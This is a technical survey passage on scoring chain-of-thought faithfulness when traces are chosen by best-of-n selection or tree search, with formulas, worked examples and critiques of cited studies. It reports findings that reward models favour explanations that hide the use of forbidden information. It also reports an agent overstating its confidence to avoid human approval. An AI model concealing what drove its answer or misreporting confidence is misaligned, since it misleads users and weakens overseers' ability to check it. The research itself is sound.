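### How far can selection move a faithfulness score?

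Selection happens after the model has finished writing, so it does not change the link between a trace and its answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CASE* about methods that sample several chains of thought and keep one according to a faithfulness criterion. Such methods may improve the output, but they don't change how the model generates answers. A planted mistake that changes trace 3's answer in 80% of runs does so whether trace 3 was the only sample or the best of 100.

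The average score of published traces can still change, because selection changes the mix of traces that readers see. Suppose 60% of a model's traces are shortcuts with a dependence of 0.1, and 40% are worked solutions with a dependence of 0.5. The average is 0.26. If a scorer picks a worked solution 80% of the time, and chooses at random among traces of the same kind, the average for published traces rises to 0.42, even though the model relies on its reasoning no more than before.

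The number of samples limits how much the mix can change. Let *p* be the probability that a trace has some property, such as mentioning a hint, and let the *n* traces be independent. The chosen trace can have the property only if at least one of the *n* traces has it, and it must have the property if they all do. Therefore

$$p^n \;\le\; P(\text{chosen trace has the property}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n.$$

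If 5% of traces mention the hint and the system samples 16, the probability that the selected trace mentions it can range from practically zero, if the scorer always avoids such traces, to 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56, if it always favors them.

Both limits still hold when *p* is an average over many questions, but they can be much too wide. If a model always mentions the hint on 5% of questions and never on the rest, the mention rate after selection is 5% whichever samples the scorer picks. It is better to estimate *p* separately for each question and average the resulting limits.

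The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the whole distribution of traces, not just one property. Let *u* be the share of the model's possible traces that score below a given trace. If ties cannot happen, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection. A trace wins if the other *n* − 1 all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and it could be any one of the *n* samples. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence from the original distribution is

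$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.81 for 5 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.62 for 100. It assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, and that each trace has a fixed score with no ties. If traces can tie or the scorer's ratings vary at random, the formula gives an upper limit. For example, if a model has no sampling randomness, all 16 traces are identical and the true divergence is zero.

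The formula depends on *n* but not on the scorer, so it gives the same divergence whether the scorer gives higher scores to candid traces or misleading ones. The divergence therefore cannot replace a measurement of which traces score higher.

### Scores for the selection step

The three scores in this part are constructions from known parts. The simplest is the selection shift, which compares the chosen trace $c^*$ with the average of all the traces the scorer could have chosen:

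$$\Delta = f(c^*) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(c_i),$$

where *f* is any trace-level faithfulness score. Suppose that the five traces in the coat example have dependence scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, with an average of 0.5. Best-of-n chose trace 3, so the shift is 0.3. Over many questions, a scorer that chose at random would have an average shift of zero.

Part of the shift comes from the choice of answer. Traces 3 and 4 both answered C, and their average dependence is 0.7. Choosing C over B therefore accounts for 0.2 of the shift, and choosing trace 3 over trace 4 for the remaining 0.1. Separating the two effects is useful when a verifier has learned to predict correctness, because such a verifier may change the average faithfulness of published traces simply by favouring certain answers.

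A positive shift does not show that the scorer valued the reasoning. To test this, a researcher can corrupt the reasoning in the winning trace, keep its style, length and final answer, and ask the scorer to choose again. Rewording the same trace without changing its logic provides a control. The sensitivity to reasoning is

$$S = P(\text{choice changes after corruption}) - P(\text{choice changes after rewording}).$$

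If corruption changes the choice on 60 of 200 questions and rewording changes it on 50, *S* is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Most of the changes after corruption could then be due to the new wording.

Corrupting only the winning trace shows whether it would still be selected if its logic were broken. If the researcher corrupted all *n* traces, a scorer that detected every fault might lower all the scores equally and keep the same winner. Corrupting them all instead tests whether the ranking depended on differences in the quality of their reasoning.

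It is also possible for a scorer to respond to something that the published trace doesn't contain. Let $g_k$ be how often the choice changes when a researcher neutralises factor *k*, after subtracting the re-run change rate, and let $d_k$ be 1 if the factor appears in the published trace and 0 if not. The containment score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_k g_k d_k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

Suppose a scorer combines a verifier's rating of the text with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Removing the verifier's rating changes the choice on 20 of 100 questions, and giving all traces the same probabilities changes it on 30. If the verifier's rating depends only on steps the reader can see, *C* is 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4, because the probabilities are not in the text.

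A trace can score 1 even if the reader cannot tell why it was selected. For example, the reader can see confident wording in a trace but cannot tell that the scorer rewarded it. A stricter version of *C* would count a factor only if the published explanation gives it as a reason for the choice, and most traces would then score 0.

### Do confidence scores respond to the links between steps?

To avoid running a separate verifier, some systems rank traces by the model's own confidence. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested three such scores. Log-likelihood is the average log probability of the tokens in the trace. Entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and a low value means high confidence. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities were from uniform.

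Kim and Kim sampled ten traces per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on two mathematics and three multiple-choice benchmarks. They disrupted the links between steps, recalculated the scores and checked how often the chosen trace had the right answer. If the scores reflected the logic of a trace, accuracy should have fallen sharply.

One disruption blocked the model's access to earlier steps while it calculated the score. For log-likelihood, with *L* tokens in the trace, the change was from

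$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k,l} \log p(s^k_l \mid q, s^{<k}, s^k_{<l}) \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k,l} \log p(s^k_l \mid q, s^k_{<l}),$$

where $s^k_l$ is token *l* of step *k* and *q* is the question. Every step is then scored as though it came directly after the question. Other disruptions shuffled the steps, removed the end of the trace, or used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, to calculate the scores.

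The paper's tables are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K is 36.39% in a main-text table but about 96% in the appendix. The averages below, over five benchmarks and three confidence scores, come from the appendix, which agrees with the paper's separate results for self-certainty.

| Model that wrote the traces | Original scores | Steps shuffled | Scored by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
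| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.0% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 45.0% | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Accuracy falls by an average of 1.2 percentage points after shuffling and 1.6 with the small model, somewhat more than the "less than 1%" that Kim and Kim report for their disruptions overall. The result for blocking access to earlier steps is hard to use because the paper's text and table disagree about which model lost the most accuracy.

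A loss of one or two points may be larger than it looks, because shuffling can remove only the accuracy that the scores gained over choosing a trace at random. Kim and Kim mention an accuracy of 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond, apparently for random selection. Their appendix gives an average of 29.1% with the original scores and 27.3% after shuffling, so shuffling removed about a third of the gain, although a benchmark of 198 questions is too small to measure that share precisely.

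Accuracy can also hide changes in the ranking. Qwen3-8B was right more than 95% of the time on MATH-500, so a scorer could often switch from one trace to another and still return the correct answer. This weakens Kim and Kim's finding that the opening part of a trace was enough for competitive selection, because they tested truncation only with that model and benchmark. The same applies to their paraphrasing test, where accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. A paraphrase is meant to preserve the logic, so stability there would be desirable anyway.

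Selecting by these confidence scores produced nearly as many correct answers when the steps were shuffled as when they were in the right order. This means we can't assume that a trace won because its steps followed from one another, at least when the scorer is a confidence measure. Verifiers and reward models use other signals, so they need to be tested separately.

Kim and Kim proposed a replacement that subtracts part of the disrupted score from the original one to isolate the contribution of the links between steps. They report that it selects better than self-certainty. However, in their own comparison on undisturbed traces, self-certainty was more accurate on all five benchmarks, averaging 58.6% against 57.9%.

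### Do reward models favour misleading explanations?

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to predict which ones people would prefer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) examines what happens when such a model scores reasoning that should not have used part of the prompt.

In their Math Book setting, the prompt contained an algebra question, a "book" that included its solution, and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In BiasQA, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that named a profession, without relying on stereotypes. To measure the effect of the forbidden information, Ferreira and colleagues repeated each test after replacing the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

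| Measure | One sample | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledged using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answer, with the profession | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answer, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: acknowledged relying on a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

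Ferreira and colleagues conclude that reward models promote explanations that conceal the use of forbidden information. Their strongest evidence comes from BiasQA, where naming the profession raised the rate of stereotypical answers by 7.6 percentage points for single samples and by 20.9 points after selection, while acknowledgements rose by only 7 points. The acknowledgement rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 BiasQA traces.

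The Math Book evidence is weaker. Accuracy rose with selection even without the solution, probably because the reward model is good at recognising correct answers. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, but with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B it grew from 11.8 to 17.5, so the direction of the change depends on the model.

The fall in acknowledgements from 2.7% to 1.7% is about three traces in a test set of 254, similar to the variation between repeated runs. With 16 samples per question, at most about 35% of questions (1 − 0.973¹⁶) would be expected to have at least one acknowledgement, so a scorer that favoured acknowledgements might have selected many more of them. But the model may have acknowledged the solution on only a few questions, which would make the true limit much lower.

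These acknowledgement rates are not disclosure rates, because they include traces that the solution did not influence. On Math Book, accuracy differed by 18.8 percentage points for single answers and 15.0 for selected ones, so the solution must have affected at least those shares of answers. Even if every acknowledgement came from an affected trace, the disclosure rate would be at most about 14% (2.7/18.8) before selection and 11% (1.7/15.0) after it. Disclosure was therefore poor before selection, and selection did little to change it.

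Ferreira and colleagues also counted a trace as unfaithful if it reached the correct or stereotypical answer without acknowledging the forbidden information, and a comparison trace written without that information did not reach the same answer. The share of unfaithful traces rose steadily with the number of samples. But the original trace was the best of up to 16 samples, while the comparison trace was one random sample, so better selection would raise this share even if the reward model only found correct answers. In Math Book, the accuracy gap between traces written with and without the information grows from 18.8 points with one sample to 93.6 − 56.4 = 37.2 points with 16. When selection is applied to both, the gap falls to 15.0 points.

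To isolate the reward model's preferences, Ferreira and colleagues ran a separate test in which a larger model wrote three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems: one wrong, one correct that acknowledged using the book, and one correct that did not. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the reward model gave lower scores to correct responses that admitted using them. Without that instruction, it rated correct responses highly whether or not they admitted this.

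This is a problem for the containment score because the reward model's score depended on the absence of an admission. A reader could check every sentence of the winning trace without discovering that a trace with the admission had lost. Publishing the winner together with the highest-scoring trace that mentions the forbidden information, if one exists, would reveal more about the selection than publishing the winner alone.

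Ferreira and colleagues tried to correct the scorer by giving it evidence of whether the forbidden information had caused the answer. For each trace, they sampled another answer to the prompt with that information removed. If the original answer was correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA) and the new one was not, they added a sentence to the scorer's input saying that the information had been used. With 16 samples, accuracy in Math Book fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, which is 41% of the way to the accuracy without the solution. The stereotype rate in BiasQA fell from 72.4% to 57.5%, which is 71% of the way to the rate without the forbidden information.

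The correction made the system less likely to choose answers that depended on forbidden information, but acknowledgements in the published explanations hardly changed, at 1.8% and 29.0%. The Math Book version also needs the correct answer to decide when to add the sentence. Adding it whenever the two answers differed does not require the correct answer, but closed only 9% of the gap in Math Book and 32% in BiasQA.

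### What if the scorer measures faithfulness?

A developer could try to solve these problems by ranking traces on a faithfulness metric, such as the added-mistakes test, and showing readers the top-ranked one. This would select for faithfulness in general only if scores on that metric correlate with scores on others.

The closest evidence comes from a training study, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It introduced FaithMATE, a framework that, like best-of-n, samples several traces per question and ranks them by one metric. FaithMATE then trains the model either to imitate the best trace or to prefer the best to the worst, and applies other metrics to new traces from the trained model.

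Sun and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and on LogiQA. They used continuous versions of the four tests by Lanham and colleagues. These versions measure how far the probability of the original answer falls after a change to the reasoning. Training on one of these metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training had no effect on the other metrics, about half the cases should still have improved by chance.

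The next table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA after training to prefer the best trace to the worst. Higher is better in the first three score columns, and closer to zero is better for paraphrasing.

| Metric used for training | Early answering | Added mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
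| Added mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled that score, left the early answering score about the same, and worsened the paraphrasing score. Across all models and datasets, it worsened paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mistake and paraphrasing metrics may reward conflicting behaviour, since the first rewards answers that change when the reasoning contains an error and the second rewards answers that stay the same when it is reworded. A model whose answer changes with any edit to its reasoning would do well on the first and badly on the second.

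Training on the unlearning test generalised better, improving the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, where Sun and colleagues left out one configuration. Training on a text-based metric improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. These results suggest that the metrics have something in common, but Sun and colleagues did not aim to show that any of them is valid.

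*CASE* gives a clearer example of metrics moving in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues compared several training methods using early answering, filler tokens and two other measures. The controlled indirect effect (CIE) is how often the answer changes when reasoning for a different answer replaces the original reasoning. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is how often the answer changes when a different question replaces the original question but the reasoning stays the same. A faithful model should have a high CIE and a low CDE.

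FRODO, an existing method that trains separate modules for reasoning and answering, raised the CIE of Qwen3-8B on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 0.904 to 0.986. The filler score fell from 0.470 to 0.074, and the CDE worsened from 0.382 to 0.466. One explanation is that the model followed whatever reasoning it received but could also answer without any. Either the reasoning or the question alone would then be enough to produce the original answer, and a single metric would show only part of this.

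Wang and colleagues' method, also called CASE, trains the model on altered reasoning and altered questions, and prevents it from looking back at most of the question while it writes its answer. The method had the highest combined score for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but on StrategyQA it worsened the CDE for two of the three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the CDE rose from 0.382 to 0.480, but the combined score improved from 0.543 to 0.723 because gains on the other three metrics outweighed the loss.

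Selection could not have produced all of these gains. On ARC-Easy, only 4.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed when filler tokens replaced the reasoning. Blocking access to the question raised that share to 61.0% without any training. A perfect selector with 16 samples could reach at most 1 − 0.958¹⁶, or about 50%, and less if the traces that affect the answer were concentrated on a few questions. Blocking access could exceed this limit because it changes how the model produces its answer instead of choosing among existing samples.

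For the same reason, these training results do not determine how much selecting on one metric would improve another. That depends on how strongly the two metrics correlate among traces for the same question. If the correlation is ρ, the relationship is linear and the selecting metric follows a normal distribution, choosing the best of *n* changes the other metric by

$$\rho\, m_n \text{ standard deviations},$$

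where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal values. For 16 traces, $m_n$ is 1.77. With a correlation of 0.2, the selecting metric would rise by 1.77 standard deviations and the other by only 0.35. With a correlation of −0.2, the other metric would fall by 0.35.

Even the gain on the metric used for selection can be due to chance. Suppose that 16 traces all have a true dependence of 0.30, and a researcher measures each one with ten planted mistakes. The highest score will average about 0.56 by chance alone. If the researcher tested that trace again with new mistakes, its expected score would be 0.30. A study of faithfulness-based selection should therefore report a fresh measurement of the selected trace on the same metric, along with at least one metric not used for selection.

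The risk is greater if developers then train a model on the selected traces, because the model can learn to satisfy the metric. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a comparable result for confidence in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. An agent rewarded both for accurate confidence and for acting without human approval will overstate its confidence on some tasks if approval depends on what it reports. A best-of-n experiment supported this prediction. This work concerns reported confidence, not reasoning, but using a metric to select explanations could create a similar incentive.

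Ranking by faithfulness also does not specifically favour correct answers. In the coat example, the system again selects trace 3, which has the highest assumed dependence score (0.8), and tells the customer that the coat costs 50 euros. The method also favours answers that are easy to change, whereas the prefix consistency method of Iwase and colleagues favours answers that reappear when the model rewrites the end of its trace.

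A system could instead choose the answer by a vote or a verifier, then publish the most faithful trace that gives this answer. In the coat example, a vote returns B, and trace 1 has the highest dependence of the three traces that support B. Readers would get a correct answer and the best available account of how one model call reached it. They would still need the vote count, because trace 1 was chosen as the explanation only after B had won.

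Scoring every trace may take too much compute in any case. Running the early-answering test after each of ten sentences, for 16 traces, takes 160 extra model calls per question. Unlearning would need 160 short training runs. To use less compute, a system could test only the trace it is about to publish and attach the result, so that readers see it but it doesn't affect which trace is chosen.

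## How can tree search be scored?

Unlike best-of-n, which chooses once between finished traces, tree search chooses many times between unfinished ones, and each choice affects which steps the model writes next. The published path is the one left after these choices. The limits on best-of-n selection assume independent samples, so they do not apply to tree search, where branches share steps.

### One round of a search

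Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of partial solutions in rounds. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each round into four stages. During selection, the controller starts at the question and follows the most promising steps to the edge of the tree. During expansion, the model writes a new step there. During simulation, an evaluator scores the result, either by rating the text or by having the model finish the solution and checking the outcome. During backpropagation, the controller uses the score to update the running average of every step on the path.

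Many systems select steps with a formula called PUCT, which DeepMind's Go programs made well known. A common form is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right].$$

Here *s* is a node, meaning the question and the steps so far, and *a* is a possible next step. $Q(s,a)$ is the average score from earlier rounds that took step *a*, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the model gives that step before any evaluation. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search took step *a* from there. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical values of 1 to 4 for *c* in mathematics. The older UCT formula leaves out *P*.

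Suppose a search on the coat question has two possible first steps, taken from traces 1 and 3. The stepwise branch starts by raising the price to 60 euros, and the shortcut branch starts with the claim that the two changes cancel out. The model gives these steps probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, *c* is 1, and $N(s)$ starts at 1. To keep the example small, each later step has only one continuation, and when the search returns to a finished path, it counts that path's score again.

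| Round | PUCT, stepwise | PUCT, shortcut | Step reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A 20% rise takes 50 to 60. | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 20% of 60 is 12. | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.78 | A rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.05 | The price is back at 50. | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.09 | The price is back at 50. | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.08 | The price is back at 50. | 0.90 |

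When the rounds run out, the controller picks either the branch with the most visits or the one with the highest average score. Here both rules lead to the shortcut, which has four visits and an average of 0.825, while the stepwise branch has two visits and an average of 0.40. The rules would have given different results after round 3, when the stepwise branch had more visits but the shortcut had the higher average.

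The system returns 50 euros and publishes the shortcut's two steps. It reached that answer because the evaluator scored "20% of 60 is 12" at 0.10. That step is correct, but it is on the stepwise branch and does not appear in the published path. If the evaluator had scored it at 0.90, the stepwise branch would have received five of the six visits, and the answer would have been 48 euros.

### What does the controller's log explain?

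The log contains everything needed to explain the controller's behaviour. The search left the stepwise branch in round 3 because 0.78 is greater than 0.72, and anyone with the scores, probabilities and visit counts can repeat the calculation, so no judge has to interpret any text.

But the log does not record why the evaluator rated the step 0.10. The evaluator is a model, and it may have made an arithmetic error, lowered the rating because of the wording, or responded to something no reader would notice. The log also does not record the reasons for the model's initial probabilities, which alone determined round 1. An account such as "the search dropped this branch because the evaluator rated its second step 0.10" therefore describes the controller faithfully but does not explain the evaluator's rating.

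A researcher can test the evaluator separately. If the evaluator writes a justification before its score, the researcher can apply the dependence tests for single traces by corrupting the justification and checking whether the score changes. If it produces only a number, the researcher can compare its scores for a corrupted step and a reworded one, as in the sensitivity test for best-of-n.

Sometimes the log contains no reason for the search's choice, because the candidates' scores were tied. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, examined 25 problems that tree search got wrong and a simpler method got right. In 12 of them, the search failed to pick the correct partial solution when the scores were tied. Explaining such a choice by the merits of the chosen step would be making up a reason, since the search chose it by a tie-break.

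### Node coverage

A node is pivotal if changing its evaluation alone would change the final answer. Node coverage is the share of these that the explanation mentions:

$$\text{node coverage} = \frac{\text{pivotal nodes mentioned in the explanation}}{\text{all pivotal nodes}}.$$

This score combines known parts, and no one has published results for it on language models. It differs from the coverage that Emmons and colleagues measure, which is whether one text contains enough reasoning to reach its output.

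To find the pivotal nodes in the coat search, the researcher can replace each score *v* with 1 − *v*, one at a time, and repeat the six rounds. If the search continues along the stepwise branch, the branch's last step, 60 − 12 = 48, scores 0.80.

| Step | Original score | Replacement | New answer | Pivotal? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% rise takes 50 to 60. | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50 | No | No |
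| 20% of 60 is 12. | 0.10 | 0.90 | 48 | Yes | No |
| A rise and a cut cancel out. | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50 | No | Yes |
| The price is back at 50. | 0.90 | 0.10 | 48 | Yes | Yes |

The published path contains one of the two pivotal nodes, so its coverage is 0.5. Adding a sentence to say that the search abandoned an attempt to take 20% off 60 euros after a low score would raise coverage to 1. Publishing the entire log would also score 1, but few people would read it. A study should therefore also report the share of mentioned nodes that are pivotal, which is 0.5 for the published path and 0.67 with the added sentence.

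Whether a node counts as pivotal can depend on the replacement value. If the researcher changes the 0.10 to 0.50 instead of 0.90, the stepwise branch wins on visits but the shortcut still wins on average score, so the node is pivotal under one final rule and not the other. In a real search, the model also has to write new steps whenever the controller reaches a part of the tree that the original search did not. The researcher then needs many runs per node and has to subtract the rate at which the result changes when the search is re-run without the edit.

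Overdetermination causes the same problem as in voting. If a branch received two low scores and either would have been enough to eliminate it, neither is pivotal, so coverage counts neither. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can handle this.

### Restoring a branch and randomising the evaluator

Changing a score shows whether an evaluation mattered. To test a pruning decision, the researcher can restore the discarded branch and let the model finish it. In the beam search from the first coat example, the controller kept the first steps of traces 1 and 4 and returned 48 euros. If trace 3 replaces trace 4, it finishes with a score of 0.90, beats trace 1's 0.80, and changes the answer to 50 euros. The early pruning was therefore pivotal, and in this case it prevented a wrong answer. With a real model, the restored branch could continue in many ways, so its influence is the average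 change across many continuations.

A broader test replaces every evaluation with a random one. If the answers stay the same about as often as in unaltered re-runs, the evaluator had little effect on them, and an explanation that attributes them to its scores is misleading. Shuffling the real scores among competing steps is better than drawing new numbers because it preserves their spread.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, ran a test of this kind on RAP, an MCTS method in which each step is a sub-question with its answer. RAP multiplies two scores, one from asking the model whether the new sub-question is useful and one from the agreement among several sampled answers to it. Qi and colleagues replaced each score in turn with random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured accuracy on two sets of maths word problems.

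| Scores used | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MultiArith | Mistral-7B, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both original | 24.34% | 56.25% | 57.22% | 91.11% |
| Random usefulness | 22.90% | 55.50% | 52.78% | 90.56% |
| Random agreement | 22.67% | 49.66% | 47.22% | 81.11% |

They concluded that the models' ratings of usefulness were nearly random. That fits Mistral-7B well, but LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on MultiArith fell by 4.4 points. The percentages imply a test of only 180 questions, so that drop is eight questions. Random agreement scores reduced accuracy more in every column, so the search did depend on that part of its evaluator.

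Accuracy may not reveal changes in what the system chooses, as in Kim and Kim's best-of-n tests, so a faithfulness study would count how often the answer to each question changed. Qi and colleagues also never randomised both scores together, so their results don't show how well the search would do with no guidance.

Chen, White and colleagues simulated evaluators of different quality by producing accurate scores from the correct answers, then inverting a chosen share of them. On database queries and maths problems, tree search did worse than ranking finished solutions when evaluator accuracy was 80% or lower. At 90%, its results rose sharply and overtook ranking. The two studies are compatible, since replacing a poor evaluator with noise barely lowers performance. The best real evaluator they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, scored the correct program above a wrong one in 93.8% of pairs on GSM8K but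 in only about 76% on the database tasks. Newer models may do better.

A more recent test used a process reward model, a scorer trained to rate individual steps. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search guided by such a model did not beat best-of-n, despite using more compute, and that the step scores became less reliable deeper in the tree. The search log would still record exactly why each branch was pruned, but a high score on a late step would not be strong evidence that the step was good.

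The search log can also omit the stage that contributes most to accuracy. In the system that Qi and colleagues proposed, MCTS only collects candidate paths. A second model then completes each path from its beginning, and the system favours paths on which the two models reach the same answer. With LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K, the search combined with a majority vote added about 4 percentage points of accuracy, and the second model added a further 37. An explanation of that system's answers would therefore have to cover the second model as well as the tree.

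### Can a language model explain a search from its log?

Very few studies directly measure faithfulness under tree search. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) mentions "a few studies" of faithfulness, and its example is Lanham and colleagues' test on single traces. The closest method to a score over a search is FLARE, described in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025). It measures how faithful a final outcome is to a completed search, but a language model simulates that search in text, with no separate controller. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the path that a language-model tree search outputs explains why that path was selected.

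Researchers have, however, tried to explain search trees outside language-model reasoning. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) recorded MCTS trees from FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. A user asks why the agent moved as it did, and Llama-3.3-70B answers using the visit counts, average values and risks in the tree. If the question is about a move the search barely explored, the system extends the tree from that point before answering.

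Lu and colleagues wrote 21 questions and checked whether each explanation mentioned the key evidence. According to their table, 15 explanations passed every check, 19 mentioned the risk and 16 mentioned the agent's chosen move, although the paper's text gives 15 for the chosen move. Like node coverage, these checks look for required evidence, but Lu and colleagues did not select that evidence by testing which parts of the tree were pivotal.

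Their sample explanation shows why mentioning the evidence is not enough. The agent moved left, and the explanation correctly gives this move the highest average value, −0.733, against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. It then gives a 34.1% risk as the reason for rejecting down, although the chosen move had a higher risk, 58.4%. A few lines later, it gives the risk of down as 78.4%. It also leaves out an available move without giving a reason. A program that compared every number with the log would have caught the conflicting risk figures for down.

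Extending the tree with new simulations after the search has finished can show what would probably have happened on a neglected branch, but those results could not have influenced the decision. An explanation that cites them should label them as new so that readers don't mistake them for reasons behind the decision.

### What a linear solution leaves out

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that written solutions to hard problems generally omit the search behind them. They write the real process as

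$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where *q* is the question, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the steps of the written solution and *a* is the answer. The exploratory thoughts $z_1$ to $z_K$ do not appear in the solution. Xiang and colleagues call them the Meta-CoT.

Their example is the windmill problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points and changes pivot whenever it meets another point. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. The solution begins by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half. The purpose of this step becomes clear only later, so the solution's author had to know the whole approach before writing the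 first line.

Xiang and colleagues use this argument to explain why models struggle with hard problems, not as a test of faithfulness, but it also describes the published path of a tree search well. A reader can check the steps from that path alone, but needs the omitted part of the search to tell whether the system found and discarded a different answer.

Publishing the whole search tree is rarely practical. Xiang and colleagues ran MCTS on one maths problem, estimating each node's value from 128 completions, and a single tree used up to 20 million tokens and cost about 100 US dollars. A short list of pivotal nodes would be far easier to read, but finding them would mean repeating parts of the search.

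A reasoning model's long trace may look like a search even when no external controller is running one. Xiang and colleagues found that traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often returned to earlier points and repeated steps. They suspect that o1's training included examples of search, but do not claim that the model runs a tree search when it answers.

What a researcher should test depends on whether the search is external or within a single trace. In an external search, the controller's program determines when a branch ends, and the log records it. In a single trace, the model generates text such as "that can't be right, let me go back", which may not describe why it changed course. Developers can also train a model to write such corrections. Xiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong steps, each followed by its correction,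 into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. With errors inserted at a rate of 50%, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 78% to 94%. A model trained this way has learned to write errors as well as fix them, so a visible correction doesn't necessarily mean that it had been pursuing the wrong idea.

A single trace keeps its abandoned attempts, so a researcher can delete or corrupt one and see whether the rest of the trace changes. The off-path part of the semantic reasoning graph measures a similar influence. In an external search where the model writes each branch from only that branch's earlier steps, deleting a dropped branch's text cannot directly change the text of the surviving branch. The dropped branch affects the search through its scores and the rounds it used.

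### Checking written search against an algorithm

Researchers can check a written search exactly if the model learned it from a known algorithm. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through 30 × 30 mazes. The training examples contained the trace of A\*, an algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled and the estimated distance remaining. Each line of a trace adds a cell to the list of candidates or marks one as explored. The paper's validator replays these operations and rejects the trace if any is illegal, such as entering a wall, or if the final route differs from the one the operations produce.

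They also trained models on swapped traces, in which each maze came with its correct route but the A\* trace of a different maze. The table covers two training sets. Wilson mazes have no loops, while Searchformer-style mazes have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. The "drunkard" mazes are cave-like, and neither model saw them in training.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct routes, normal traces | Of these, with a valid trace | Correct routes, swapped traces |
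|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Drunkard | 0.0% | – | 11.7% |
| Searchformer-style | Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Drunkard | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

The swapped models never produced a valid trace for a maze they solved. Yet the Wilson version was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained on routes alone. This is strong evidence that search-like text can accompany a large gain in accuracy even when it doesn't describe a search that finds the answer.

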